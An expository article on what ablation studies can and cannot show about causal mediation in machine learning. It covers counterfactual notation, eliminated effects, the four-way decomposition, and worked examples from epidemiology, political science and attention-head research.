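# What Ablation Studies Can and Cannot Establish About Causal Mediation in Machine Learning

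## Ablation studies and claims about causal chains

In machine learning, ablation means removing, disabling or disturbing one part of a system to see what changes. The part can be a layer of a neural network, a single neuron, a step in preparing the data or a term in the quantity that training minimises. Researchers compare the system's results with and without the part, and attribute the difference to that part.

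Researchers also use ablations to support more ambitious claims about causal chains. They often explain why a new method works by claiming that it changes some intermediate property of the network, and that this change improves the result. The usual evidence is an ablation of the intermediate property. How well this ablation supports the explanation depends on exactly what the experiment compares and on assumptions that researchers rarely state.

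The word "ablation" comes from medicine, where it means the surgical removal or destruction of tissue. In the nineteenth century, physiologists made it a research method, damaging chosen regions of animals' brains and noting which abilities the animals lost. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining neural networks, describes the reasoning behind such lesion studies: if damaging a region impairs some behaviour, researchers assume that the region helps produce it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to technical systems in a 1975 tutorial on programs for understanding speech. As Hütten, Hölken and colleagues recount in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell had in mind complex systems made of separate modules of knowledge. Engineers had designed every module but could not always say how much each one contributed,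 so removing one and rerunning the program was a practical way to find out.

Removing a part only works if the program still runs without it. Otherwise, researchers can swap in a cruder part. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and classed 59% as modifications and 41% as removals. They also found that nearly half of the submissions to ICLR, a leading conference, between 2023 and 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

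Reviewers ask for ablation studies because a new method usually combines several changes. It may include a new network design, a custom training objective and a new way of varying the training data, and the overall result does not show which of these caused the improvement. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for research students, lists the common designs: removing each component from the full system in turn, adding components to the baseline one at a time, or replacing a component with a simpler alternative. A clean result supports a statement such as "this component contributes 2% on this benchmark", but it does not show that the component would help on another benchmark or that it acts independently of the other components.

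### Two kinds of ablation

In a training-time ablation, researchers train the model again without the part being studied. DETR, a network that finds and labels objects in images, has an encoder, a stack of layers that relates different regions of the image to one another. When DETR's developers trained a version without any encoder layers, it scored 3.9 points lower on average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, according to Hütten and colleagues.

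In an inference-time ablation, researchers disable part of a model that is already trained. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They then set all the incoming connections of one neuron to zero and repeated the test. Disabling one neuron reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another in the same layer reduced it by only 1.4. Other techniques listed in *Causal Abstraction* include replacing a neuron's activity with its average over many inputs, adding random noise to it, and substituting the value it takes on a different input.

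Inference-time ablation is closer to what brain researchers do, but training-time ablation is more common. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) noted that ablation studies in machine learning mostly altered a network's layers or its implementation.

The two can give very different impressions of the same part. Hütten and colleagues predicted from the original DETR experiments that the encoder would be the least sensitive of the main components they planned to damage. They took a trained DETR, zeroed a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention layers, and repeated this with 100 random selections. A score for how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones fell by 39 points from about 70, the largest drop for any component. The 39 points and the earlier 3.9 are on different metrics and come from different interventions, so their ratio is meaningless.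 The reversal in ranking is more informative. A plausible explanation is that a network trained without an encoder can learn to compensate, whereas the later layers of a finished DETR have learned to depend on the encoder's output.

Evidence from retraining supports the same conclusion. When Meyes and colleagues disabled up to 80% of the filters in one layer of a larger image classifier, brief retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. An inference-time ablation therefore measures what a trained network relies on, while a training-time ablation measures what training cannot make up for. Claims about why a training method works mostly concern what training cannot make up for, but researchers sometimes support them with inference-time ablations.

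### Causal graphs and notation

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second directly, not through any other variable in the diagram. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, illustrate the idea with a study of unemployed people in which 1,249 randomly chosen participants received an invitation to job-search workshops and 552 received a booklet of tips. The treatment is the variable that the experimenters set, here the workshop invitation or the booklet. The outcome is the variable they care about, here depressive symptoms. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment changes the outcome. The proposed mediator was re-employment. The idea was that the workshops help people find jobs, and having a job improves their mood.

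The graph for this proposal runs from workshop to re-employment to mood, with a second arrow directly from workshop to mood. The second arrow represents every other route, such as the confidence a participant may gain whether or not they find a job. Comparing the two groups shows whether the workshops help, but not how much of that help comes through re-employment.

To separate the routes, statisticians write down outcomes under settings that may never have occurred. With X for the treatment, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome:

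- Y(x) is the outcome when an experimenter sets the treatment to x and leaves the mediator alone.
- M(x) is the value that the mediator takes by itself under treatment x.
- Y(x, m) is the outcome when an experimenter sets the treatment to x and the mediator to m.

Treatment is 1 when on and 0 when off. The rule Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x) connects the expressions. It means that setting the mediator to the value it would have had anyway does not change the outcome.

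The notation also allows mixtures such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with the treatment on and the mediator at its untreated value. For the job-seekers, this would be the mood of someone who attended the workshop but had the employment status they would have had with the booklet. Nobody can observe this outcome, since each participant received either the workshop or the booklet. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that estimating such quantities requires assumptions that no study design can guarantee.

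These mixtures are needed because the direct route is easier to isolate than the mediated one. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, points out that an experimenter can isolate the direct route by holding the mediator constant. No variable can be held constant to block the direct route and leave only the path through the mediator. An ablation holds the mediator constant, so it directly measures the effect that remains when the mediator cannot change. Any conclusion about the mediated part must be inferred from that remaining effect.

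### A running example

Suppose researchers propose a new training method for image classifiers. They report that it makes the network's features more diverse, and that more diverse features raise accuracy. Features are the numbers that the network computes from an image just before it chooses a label, and they are diverse when many of them vary independently. The method is the treatment X (1 for the new method, 0 for ordinary training), feature diversity is the proposed mediator M, and accuracy on unseen images is the outcome Y. The proposed chain is X → M → Y, and a direct arrow from X to Y represents any effect of the method on accuracy that doesn't go through feature diversity.

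To test the chain, the researchers train a third version with the new method plus a penalty that holds diversity at a low level, m₀. The results table in such a paper usually has three rows, one for each version, or arm, of the experiment. The figures below are invented, and the last column adds the notation.

| Arm | Accuracy (%) | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | Y(0) |
| Full method | 75 | Y(1) |
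| Full method without M | 70 | Y(1, m₀) |

In the table, the method adds five points and suppressing diversity removes all five. But the table has no row for the baseline without M, Y(0, m₀), which is the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under the same penalty.

The three printed rows would be the same whether this fourth arm scored 70 or 65. If it also scores 70, the method adds nothing once diversity is low, so its benefit did depend on diversity. If it scores 65, low diversity lowers accuracy by five points with or without the method. The method still raises accuracy from 65 to 70 when diversity is suppressed, so its full benefit remains.

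Krishnamachari explains that experiments that vary one factor at a time from a fixed starting point cannot detect interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A full factorial design can detect them because it runs every combination. Two factors at two levels each give four combinations, and the usual table includes only three of them. Adding the fourth arm allows researchers to compute the eliminated effect, which is the part of the method's benefit that disappears when M is fixed.

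### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers draw at least three different conclusions from tables like this one.

The weakest claim is that the part contributes to performance. In the example, accuracy with the new method is higher when diversity is unconstrained than when the penalty suppresses it, that is, Y(1) > Y(1, m₀). The second and third rows of the table are enough to support this claim.

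A stronger claim is that the part is needed for the method's benefit. The benefit is Y(1) − Y(0) when diversity is left free and Y(1, m₀) − Y(0, m₀) when it is suppressed. The claim is that the benefit with diversity suppressed is zero or close to it. Checking this requires all four arms, because it involves comparing the two differences.

A part mediates a method's effect if the method works by changing that part. Here, the method must change diversity, so that M(1) differs from M(0), and that particular change must raise accuracy.

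A method can depend on a component that does not mediate its effect. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only with aspirin, and who takes aspirin only when on the drug. Aspirin is then a mediator, because the drug leads the patient to take it. If a second patient responded to the drug in the same way but had taken aspirin every day for years, aspirin would be a moderator, a variable that the size of the drug's effect depends on, and the drug would not change the patient's aspirin use. Withholding aspirin would eliminate the drug's benefit in both patients, so that experiment alone cannot show whether aspirin is a mediator or a moderator.

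Research on the internals of language models has a version of the same problem, often involving attention heads, the parallel units through which a model passes information between words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarises the standard procedure, which is to remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer whether the head is necessary for the task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applied this procedure to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it repeated a sequence of words. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and re-tested them on the other half. Disabling one of the five lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads.

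Even so, Huang claims only an intervention effect for these five heads, not that they carry out the copying. An intervention effect is the third rung on the paper's ladder of five claims: correlation, decodability (another program can read the information from the component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Huang also calls a single-head ablation "not self-certifying". In the running example, a drop in accuracy under the penalty is likewise an intervention effect, while the researchers' explanation of their method is a claim higher on the ladder.

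### The inference written out

The step from the results table to the causal chain is easier to examine as an argument with premises:

1. X changes M.
2. Without M, the benefit of X disappears.
3. The ablation disturbed nothing else that affects Y.
4. The result would recur in new training runs.

Therefore M mediates the effect of X on Y.

The three-row table provides little of this. To show that the method changes diversity, the researchers have to measure diversity with and without the method, but the table reports only accuracy. To show that the benefit disappears, they need the fourth arm. The premise that nothing else was disturbed would fail if, for instance, the penalty also slowed learning in general. Showing that the result recurs takes repeated runs, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in accuracy. Krishnamachari lists ablations with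 a single run per arm as a common failing.

Researchers seldom state premises of this kind. In *Position*, which calls for researchers to disclose them, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known papers that explain the internals of neural networks in causal language. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five presented a measurement, such as the size of an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what would have to be true for the measurement to support it. Lin and Liu summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification", meaning that measuring what changed after an intervention does not by itself establish why it changed.

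They chose the ten papers by hand, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include one. Neither audit focused on papers that propose training methods. The argument for stating the premises is mainly logical, because readers cannot check unstated assumptions.

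The conclusion can be false even when all four premises are true. Suppose that ordinary training yields 40 independent features, the new method yields 60, and the penalty reduces the number to 5. Suppose also that the method needs at least 30 independent features to improve accuracy, and that having more than 30 makes no difference. The method then does increase diversity, and its benefit does vanish when only 5 independent features remain. The penalty may have no side effects, and the result may recur in every run. Yet the rise from 40 to 60 contributes nothing, because ordinary training already provides all the diversity the method needs. Diversity is a moderator in this case, but the researchers would have reported it as a mediator. To catch the mistake, they would need the new method's accuracy with diversity held at 40, which is Y(1, M(0)) and is not in the four-arm table.

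## What removing a mediator measures

The comparison itself caused the false conclusion in the example with 40, 60 and 5 independent features, since the ablation had no side effects and the results were consistent across training runs. Fixing a mediator blocks the route through it but can also change how well the treatment works by every other route, and an ablation measures both changes together.

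Simple algebra shows how they combine, most clearly for an ideal ablation. In an ideal ablation, researchers can set M to exactly the level they choose without disturbing anything else, and they have trained enough models to know the average accuracy of every arm.

### Three effects from four arms

The total effect is the difference the treatment makes when experimenters leave the mediator alone:

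Total effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The controlled direct effect is the difference the treatment makes when they hold the mediator at one chosen level m, known as the reference level:

Controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

The eliminated effect is the part of the total effect that disappears when they do so:

Eliminated effect at m = total effect − controlled direct effect at m

In the running example, the total effect is 5 points. The fourth arm is ordinary training under the diversity penalty. If it scores 70, the controlled direct effect is 0 and the eliminated effect is 5. If it scores 65, the controlled direct effect is 5 and the eliminated effect is 0.

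Rearranging the terms makes the role of the missing fourth arm clearer:

Eliminated effect at m = [Y(1) − Y(1, m)] − [Y(0) − Y(0, m)]

The first bracket is the drop that a standard ablation table reports for removing M from the full method. The second bracket is the drop for removing M from the baseline. The standard table therefore gives the eliminated effect only if the second drop is zero.

In some systems, though not all, the eliminated effect is the part of the benefit that passes through M. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) uses the example of a teaching programme that affects exam scores partly by changing how much homework students do. Suppose the programme adds 2 hours of homework, each hour adds 3 points, and the programme adds another 4 points directly. The total effect is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 points. Holding homework constant leaves 4 points, and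 the 6 points that disappear are those that came through homework.

The subtraction works here because an hour of homework adds 3 points with or without the programme, so the two do not interact. Researchers long relied on this property when they estimated mediation with linear equations. Pearl points out that it fails in nonlinear systems. If the outcome needs both the treatment and the mediator, the treatment has no effect when the mediator is held at zero but does have an effect when it is held at a high value. The result of the subtraction then depends on where the experimenter holds the mediator.

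When there is interaction, the eliminated effect is the sum of two quantities, only one of which is mediation. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for health researchers, concludes that the difference then "no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation". That is too pessimistic, because the sum still has a definite meaning.

### What the eliminated effect contains

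The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele worked out the sum, and the political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen later built an experimental design on it. The derivation starts from the total effect, with the mediator written out:

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The next step is to subtract and add the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)):

Total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

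The first bracket is the natural indirect effect. The treatment stays on, and only the mediator moves, from its untreated to its treated value. The second bracket is the natural direct effect, which is the difference the treatment makes when the mediator stays at its untreated value. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from both sides gives

Eliminated effect at m = natural indirect effect + {[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]}

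The expression in curly brackets is the reference interaction, which is the change in the treatment's direct effect when the mediator moves from the reference level m to its ordinary untreated level, M(0). It does not include the treated value M(1), so it can be large even if the treatment does not affect the mediator.

This explains the earlier example, in which the method needed at least 30 independent features to work. With the method on, the score is 75 at both 40 and 60 features, so the natural indirect effect is 75 − 75 = 0. The method adds 5 points with 40 features and, if the fourth arm scores 70, none with 5 features. The reference interaction is then 5 − 0 = 5 points, which is the whole eliminated effect.

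The reference interaction is zero if the treatment's direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* (Howe, Smith and colleagues, 2016) makes the equivalent point that controlled and natural direct effects are equal when exposure and mediator do not interact. The reference interaction is also zero if the experimenter chooses m = M(0), because the two differences inside the curly brackets are then identical.

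### The four-way decomposition

The natural indirect effect can itself contain interaction. A mediator may improve the outcome by itself, or only in combination with the treatment. The pure indirect effect isolates what the change in the mediator achieves with the treatment off:

Pure indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The rest of the natural indirect effect is the mediated interaction, the extra effect that the same change in the mediator has when the treatment is on. The total effect is the sum of the controlled direct effect, the reference interaction, the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. The last three add up to the eliminated effect.

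The formulas become short when M can only be 0 (absent) or 1 (present) and the ablation sets it to 0. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, set them out in nearly the notation used here. They all build on one quantity, the additive interaction:

I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

This is the amount by which the joint effect of X and M exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

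| Component | Formula | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | Neither mediation nor interaction |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | Interaction only |
| Mediated interaction | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | Mediation and interaction |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | Mediation only |

Both components that involve mediation contain the factor M(1) − M(0), so they are zero if the treatment does not change the mediator. The reference interaction contains M(0) instead, so it requires the mediator to be present even without the treatment.

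The difference can be large in practice. VanderWeele applied the decomposition to a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer and is also associated with heavier smoking. He used data on 1,836 patients and 1,452 people without the disease, with cigarettes per day as the mediator. People with two copies of the variant had an estimated 77% higher risk than people with none. Fixing smoking at zero would eliminate about 61% of that excess, but only about 6% of the excess came from the variant making people smoke more. Most of the eliminated part, 55% of the excess, was reference interaction, meaning that the variant was more dangerous in people who smoked and would have smoked anyway.

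These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 101% for the share due to reference interaction. The data are also observational, so the causal reading needs further assumptions. Even so, the case shows how intervening on a variable could remove most of an effect that hardly passes through it. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns that if an intermediate mediates half of an effect, blocking it would not necessarily prevent half of the cases.

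### Three worlds with identical results

Consider an experiment with a binary mediator and these four results:

| | M left alone | M set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 68 | 60 |
| X off | 60 | 60 |

The total effect is 68 − 60 = 8 points. The controlled direct effect with M at 0 is 60 − 60 = 0, so the eliminated effect is the full 8 points. The method helps, its benefit vanishes without M, and removing M does not harm the baseline. Although this is a very clean ablation result, at least three different causal structures produce exactly these figures.

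In world A, M is 1 whether X is on or off, and it affects the outcome only when X is on. For example, X might be a higher learning rate and M a normalisation layer that both networks contain. The higher rate brings no gain without the layer. X does not change M, so M mediates none of X's effect.

In world B, X switches M from 0 to 1, and M alone adds 8 points. Researchers usually have this in mind when they propose a causal chain. In their account, the new training method makes features diverse, and diverse features raise accuracy no matter what produced them.

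In world C, X again switches M from 0 to 1, but M helps only when X is on. For example, the method might make features diverse and also train the final layer to use that diversity. An ordinarily trained final layer would gain nothing from it.

To compute the components, one needs the outcomes with M set to 1. With X on, this outcome is 68 in every world. With X off, it is 60 in worlds A and C and 68 in world B. The additive interaction is therefore 68 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 8 in worlds A and C, and 68 − 60 − 68 + 60 = 0 in world B. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

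| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with X off, M(0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M with X on, M(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive interaction, I | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Controlled direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference interaction | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 8 × 0 = 0 |
| Mediated interaction | 8 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 × 0 = 0 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | 8 | 8 |
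| Eliminated effect | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The natural indirect effect, the sum of the two rows above it, ranges from none of the benefit to all of it, while the eliminated effect is always 8. More training runs would not narrow this range, because the four figures are already exact.

A match is an everyday example of world A. Striking a match normally lights it, but removing the oxygen from the room eliminates that effect entirely. Striking works by producing heat, not by supplying oxygen, which was already in the room.

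Worlds B and C both involve mediation, and the distinction between them is subtler. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) illustrate it with two kinds of disease in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Strong radiation can permanently damage the gonads, causing infertility even after the radiation has stopped, which corresponds to world B. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, as in world C. They add that many real diseases mix the two, and that a risk factor may do reversible damage at low doses and permanent damage at high ones.

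M is thus a moderator in world A, a mediator in world B, and both in world C. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, warns that it can be hard to tell mediators from moderators and other third variables. A variable can be both because "mediator" concerns whether the treatment changes M, while "moderator" concerns whether the treatment's effect depends on M.

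### Measurements that separate the worlds

Researchers can distinguish world A from the others without a new training run by measuring M in the two arms where they did not remove it. In world A, M would be 1 in both arms. In worlds B and C, it would be 0 without the treatment and 1 with it. A paper that omits this measurement may be proposing a mediator that the treatment never changed.

Separating world B from the others takes one new arm, with X off and M set to 1. Accuracy rises to 68 in world B and stays at 60 in worlds A and C. Together, the two checks identify all three worlds:

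| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does X change M? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy with X off and M set to 1 | 60 | 68 | 60 |

The new arm also helps developers decide whether to keep the training method. In world B, they could drop it and get the same benefit by raising M in some easier way, whereas in world C, raising M without the method would do nothing. Readers of a paper that reports only the original four arms can't predict which would happen.

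M can still be a mediator even if setting it to 1 without the treatment does not help. In world C, all 8 points pass through the change in M, but that change works only when the treatment is present.

### The choice of reference level

So far the ablation has set M to 0. Researchers could equally set M to 1 in both arms and measure how much of the treatment's benefit disappears. In world A, the treatment still raises accuracy from 60 to 68, so the controlled direct effect is 8 and the eliminated effect is 0. World C gives the same figures. In world B, accuracy is 68 with or without the treatment, so the controlled direct effect is 0 and the eliminated effect is still 8.

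| Eliminated effect | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M set to 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| M set to 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In world A this is unsurprising, since M was 1 anyway, just as a match lights as usual in a room where someone has made sure that there is oxygen. World C is more troubling because the entire benefit is mediated, yet the eliminated effect is zero. By the identity, the eliminated effect is the sum of the natural indirect effect and the reference interaction. The natural indirect effect is still 8, because its definition does not involve the reference level. The reference interaction is now the treatment's direct effect with M at 0, which is 0, minus its direct effect with M at 1, which is 8. The sum is therefore 8 − 8 = 0.

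The size of an eliminated effect depends on the level at which researchers hold the mediator, so the result can't be interpreted unless they report that level. In the same system, removing M can eliminate a benefit that holding M constant at another level leaves intact.

The same problem affects mediators that vary by degree, such as feature diversity. Suppose that accuracy follows the equation Y = a + bX + cM + dXM, where d is the strength of the interaction. Substituting this into the definition gives

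Reference interaction at m = d × [M(0) − m]

The reference interaction grows with the distance between the mediator's ordinary level and the level the ablation imposes. If ordinary training gives 40 independent features, reducing that number to 5 produces a reference interaction seven times as large as reducing it to 35. Drastic ablations are attractive because they produce clear differences, but under this equation they also add the most interaction to the result.

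Holding the mediator at its untreated level, M(0), removes the reference interaction, so the eliminated effect equals the natural indirect effect. In the feature example, this means training with the new method while keeping diversity at 40. This is harder than suppressing diversity because the experimenter has to set it to a specific value. That value must match M(0) in each case, and M(0) may differ between trained models or test images.

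Averages can hide such differences. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) gives an extreme example with two equally common kinds of unit, which here could be two kinds of test image. For one kind, the treatment switches the mediator from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 when treatment and mediator match and 0 otherwise. For the other kind, the treatment switches the mediator from 1 to 0, and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise.

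For every unit, the natural indirect effect is 1, the largest possible. But the average outcome is 1 with and without the treatment, and it is 0.5 whenever the experimenter fixes the mediator, whatever the treatment, so the total, controlled direct and eliminated effects are all 0 on average. The treatment does not change the average level of the mediator either. Effects in a real system would not be expected to cancel so exactly, but the example shows that finding no interaction on average does not justify subtracting one effect from another. Imai and colleagues explain that the no-interaction assumption has to hold for each unit, and that their experiments cannot test it directly because they observe only one of the outcomes involved for each unit.

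There is little reason to assume that interaction is absent in machine learning, where components feed into the same nonlinear calculations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found interaction inside several language models.

### Does an interaction count as a mechanism?

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen accept that the eliminated effect mixes mediation with interaction, but they do not regard this as a defect. In their view, a causal mechanism can be either a process by which the treatment produces its effect or an interaction that determines the context in which it does so. Both help explain why an effect occurs and tell researchers how they could change it. On this view, an eliminated effect is evidence that the variable belongs to the mechanism in one of these two roles.

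Their main illustration is an experiment in which 1,650 respondents rated invented US Supreme Court nominees whose race, age, religion, work experience and other attributes varied at random. The profiles left out the nominee's party for 764 respondents and told the other 886 whether the nominee was a Democrat or a Republican. The treatment was the nominee's race, the proposed mediator was the nominee's party, and the outcome was support for the nominee.

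Among the 583 Democratic respondents, those who were not told the nominee's party were more likely to support nominees from racial minorities than white nominees. They may have assumed that a Black nominee was a fellow Democrat. Stating the party fixes that belief, so the researchers could compare the effect of race with and without party information. The eliminated effects were generally positive, and were clearest for Black nominees relative to white ones. The researchers concluded that party is part of the explanation, but they could not separate mediation, in which respondents infer party from race, from interaction, in which race matters differently once the party is known. They reported separate results for each stated party, Democrat and Republican.

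They accept this ambiguity in exchange for weaker assumptions. A conventional mediation study would have asked respondents to guess the nominee's party and then related the guesses to their support for the nominee. But people who guess differently may also have different politics, which could affect their support directly. Assigning the party at random removes this problem. The stronger assumptions would let researchers estimate the indirect effect separately, but no experimental design can guarantee that those assumptions are true.

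A second experiment by the same researchers shows that the result can be ambiguous. They asked 1,247 Americans whether they would support a pre-emptive strike on a country developing nuclear weapons. Respondents were somewhat less willing to attack a democracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the description also said that the country wanted the weapons for a regional conflict, the effect of democracy more than doubled. Fixing the level of threat therefore increased the effect that threat was supposed to explain. An earlier study by other researchers had estimated that perceived threat mediated part of the reluctance to attack democracies. Both findings could be correct if a reference interaction in the opposite direction outweighed the mediated effect, although the earlier estimate may also have been biased. The researchers still concluded that threat is part of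 the mechanism, which is true under their definition but is a much weaker claim than most readers would assume.

Imai and colleagues reserve the term "causal mechanism" for a process that transmits the effect, and they measure it by the indirect effect. They acknowledge that an older tradition, which includes the philosopher John Mackie, treats a mechanism as a set of components that together always produce the outcome. For a burning match, such a set would include oxygen. They object that finding an interaction between two components does not reveal a process leading from one to the other. An experimenter can establish an interaction by setting both the treatment and the mediator at random, without learning whether the treatment would have changed the mediator.

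They apply this to a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region at the front of the brain while volunteers responded to offers. The pulses changed responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair ones, so the fairness of the offer and activity in the region interacted. But this does not necessarily mean that unfair offers lead to rejection by changing activity in that region. The region might be equally active for all offers and still be necessary for acting on a sense of unfairness, as in world A. Earlier brain scans, which measured the mediator, had found the region active when people decided whether to reject unfair offers. This makes the process more plausible, but the pulses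 could not have provided that evidence.

The two groups disagree more about the meaning of "mechanism" than about the facts. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen acknowledge that their design cannot separate the indirect effect from the interaction, and Imai and colleagues do not deny that interactions are worth knowing about. Usage in machine learning is closer to the narrower definition. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey of that field, describes ablation as a way to find out how important components are, rather than how they affect one another.

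The narrower definition is appropriate for claims about training methods. An eliminated effect, however large, cannot establish that "the method improves accuracy by making features more diverse", because that claim describes a process. It can support the claim that "the method's benefit depends on diverse features", which describes either an interaction or a process. If world A is true, researchers who believe the first claim will look for methods that increase diversity further, and accuracy will not improve. The second claim would have led them to check that diversity is already high enough wherever they plan to use the method.

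## Confirming each link and measuring the whole path

Researchers can support a claim of mediation by testing its two links separately. In the running example, one experiment would test whether the new training method makes features more diverse. Another would leave out the method, raise diversity by other means, such as a bonus in the training objective, and test whether accuracy rises. Even if both links are confirmed, these experiments don't establish that the method improves accuracy through diversity.

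### The case for testing links separately

The psychologists Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) defend this strategy in *Establishing a Causal Chain*. They illustrate it with a 1974 study of whether interviewers' stereotypes can make job applicants perform badly. In one experiment, white participants interviewed either a Black or a white applicant, and their body language was more distant towards the Black applicant. In another, interviewers working with the researchers copied either the more distant or the less distant body language while interviewing white applicants. The applicants treated more distantly performed worse.

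This design is strong because the researchers set the cause themselves in both experiments. The usual alternative in psychology was to randomise only the treatment, measure the mediator and the outcome, and use regression to see whether the mediator accounted for the effect. That shows only a correlation between the mediator and the outcome, which a third variable may explain. A machine-learning paper has the same weakness if it only reports that networks with more diverse features tended to score higher.

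Spencer and colleagues recommend separate experiments when the mediator is easy both to measure and to manipulate. If it is easy to manipulate but hard to measure, they recommend disturbing it and checking whether the treatment still works, which is in effect an ablation. In their example, people who freely chose to write an essay against their own opinion then shifted their opinion towards the essay, and the theory was that an unpleasant feeling of tension drove the shift. When experimenters gave the writers a dummy pill and told them it would make them tense, the shift disappeared, presumably because the writers blamed the pill for the feeling. Spencer and colleagues require such a manipulation to affect the proposed process and to affect the outcome in no other way.

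They also admit two drawbacks of testing links separately. First, the mediator researchers measure in one experiment must be the same variable they manipulate in the other. In the running example, a bonus could raise the diversity score by adding independently varying features unrelated to the images' labels, while the method adds useful ones. Second, the design does not easily show how much of the effect the mediator explains. Spencer and colleagues consider this acceptable because experimenters usually care more about establishing causation than about dividing up an effect.

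The second drawback is more serious than they suggest. Even if both experiments are flawless, the mediator may carry none of the treatment's effect, or may counteract it.

### Why two average links do not make a path

Imai and colleagues object that experiments measure average effects, while both links of a causal path must hold in the same case. If the treatment changes the mediator in some cases and the mediator affects the outcome only in others, both average effects are positive but no case contains the whole path.

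Suppose researchers test a method on equal numbers of two kinds of task. On tasks of kind A, the method raises M by 2 units, but M has no effect on the score. On tasks of kind B, each unit of M adds 2 points to the score, but the method does not change M.

| | Effect of X on M | Effect on Y of one unit of M | Effect of X on Y through M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | +2 | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Kind B | 0 | +2 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
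| Average | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Separate experiments on the two links would show that the method raises M by 1 on average and that each unit of M adds 1 point on average. Multiplying these averages suggests that the method gains 1 point through M, but it gains nothing through M on any task.

The indirect effect can also have the opposite sign to the one that the links suggest:

| | Effect of X on M | Effect on Y of one unit of M | Effect of X on Y through M |
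|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | +3 | −1 | 3 × (−1) = −3 |
| Kind B | −1 | +3 | (−1) × 3 = −3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −3 |

Both links again average +1, but the method loses 3 points through M on every task because it raises M where M is harmful and lowers M where M is helpful.

The general rule is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across cases:

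Average indirect effect = (average effect of X on M) × (average effect of M on Y) + covariance of the two effects

The covariance is −1 in the first example and −4 in the second, so the average indirect effects are 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 4 = −3. The covariance can also be positive. If the method raised M by 2 on exactly the tasks where each unit of M adds 2 points, and neither effect existed on the other tasks, both average links would still be +1, but the average indirect effect would be +2.

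Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2009) gave a similar example in their talk *Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms*, with a mediator and an outcome that can each only be 0 or 1. In 30% of cases, the treatment switches the mediator on, which switches the outcome off. In 10%, the treatment switches the mediator off, which switches the outcome on. In the other 60%, the treatment does not affect the mediator, but the mediator switches the outcome on. The average effect of the treatment on the mediator and the average effect of the mediator on the outcome are both +0.2, but the average indirect effect is −0.2.

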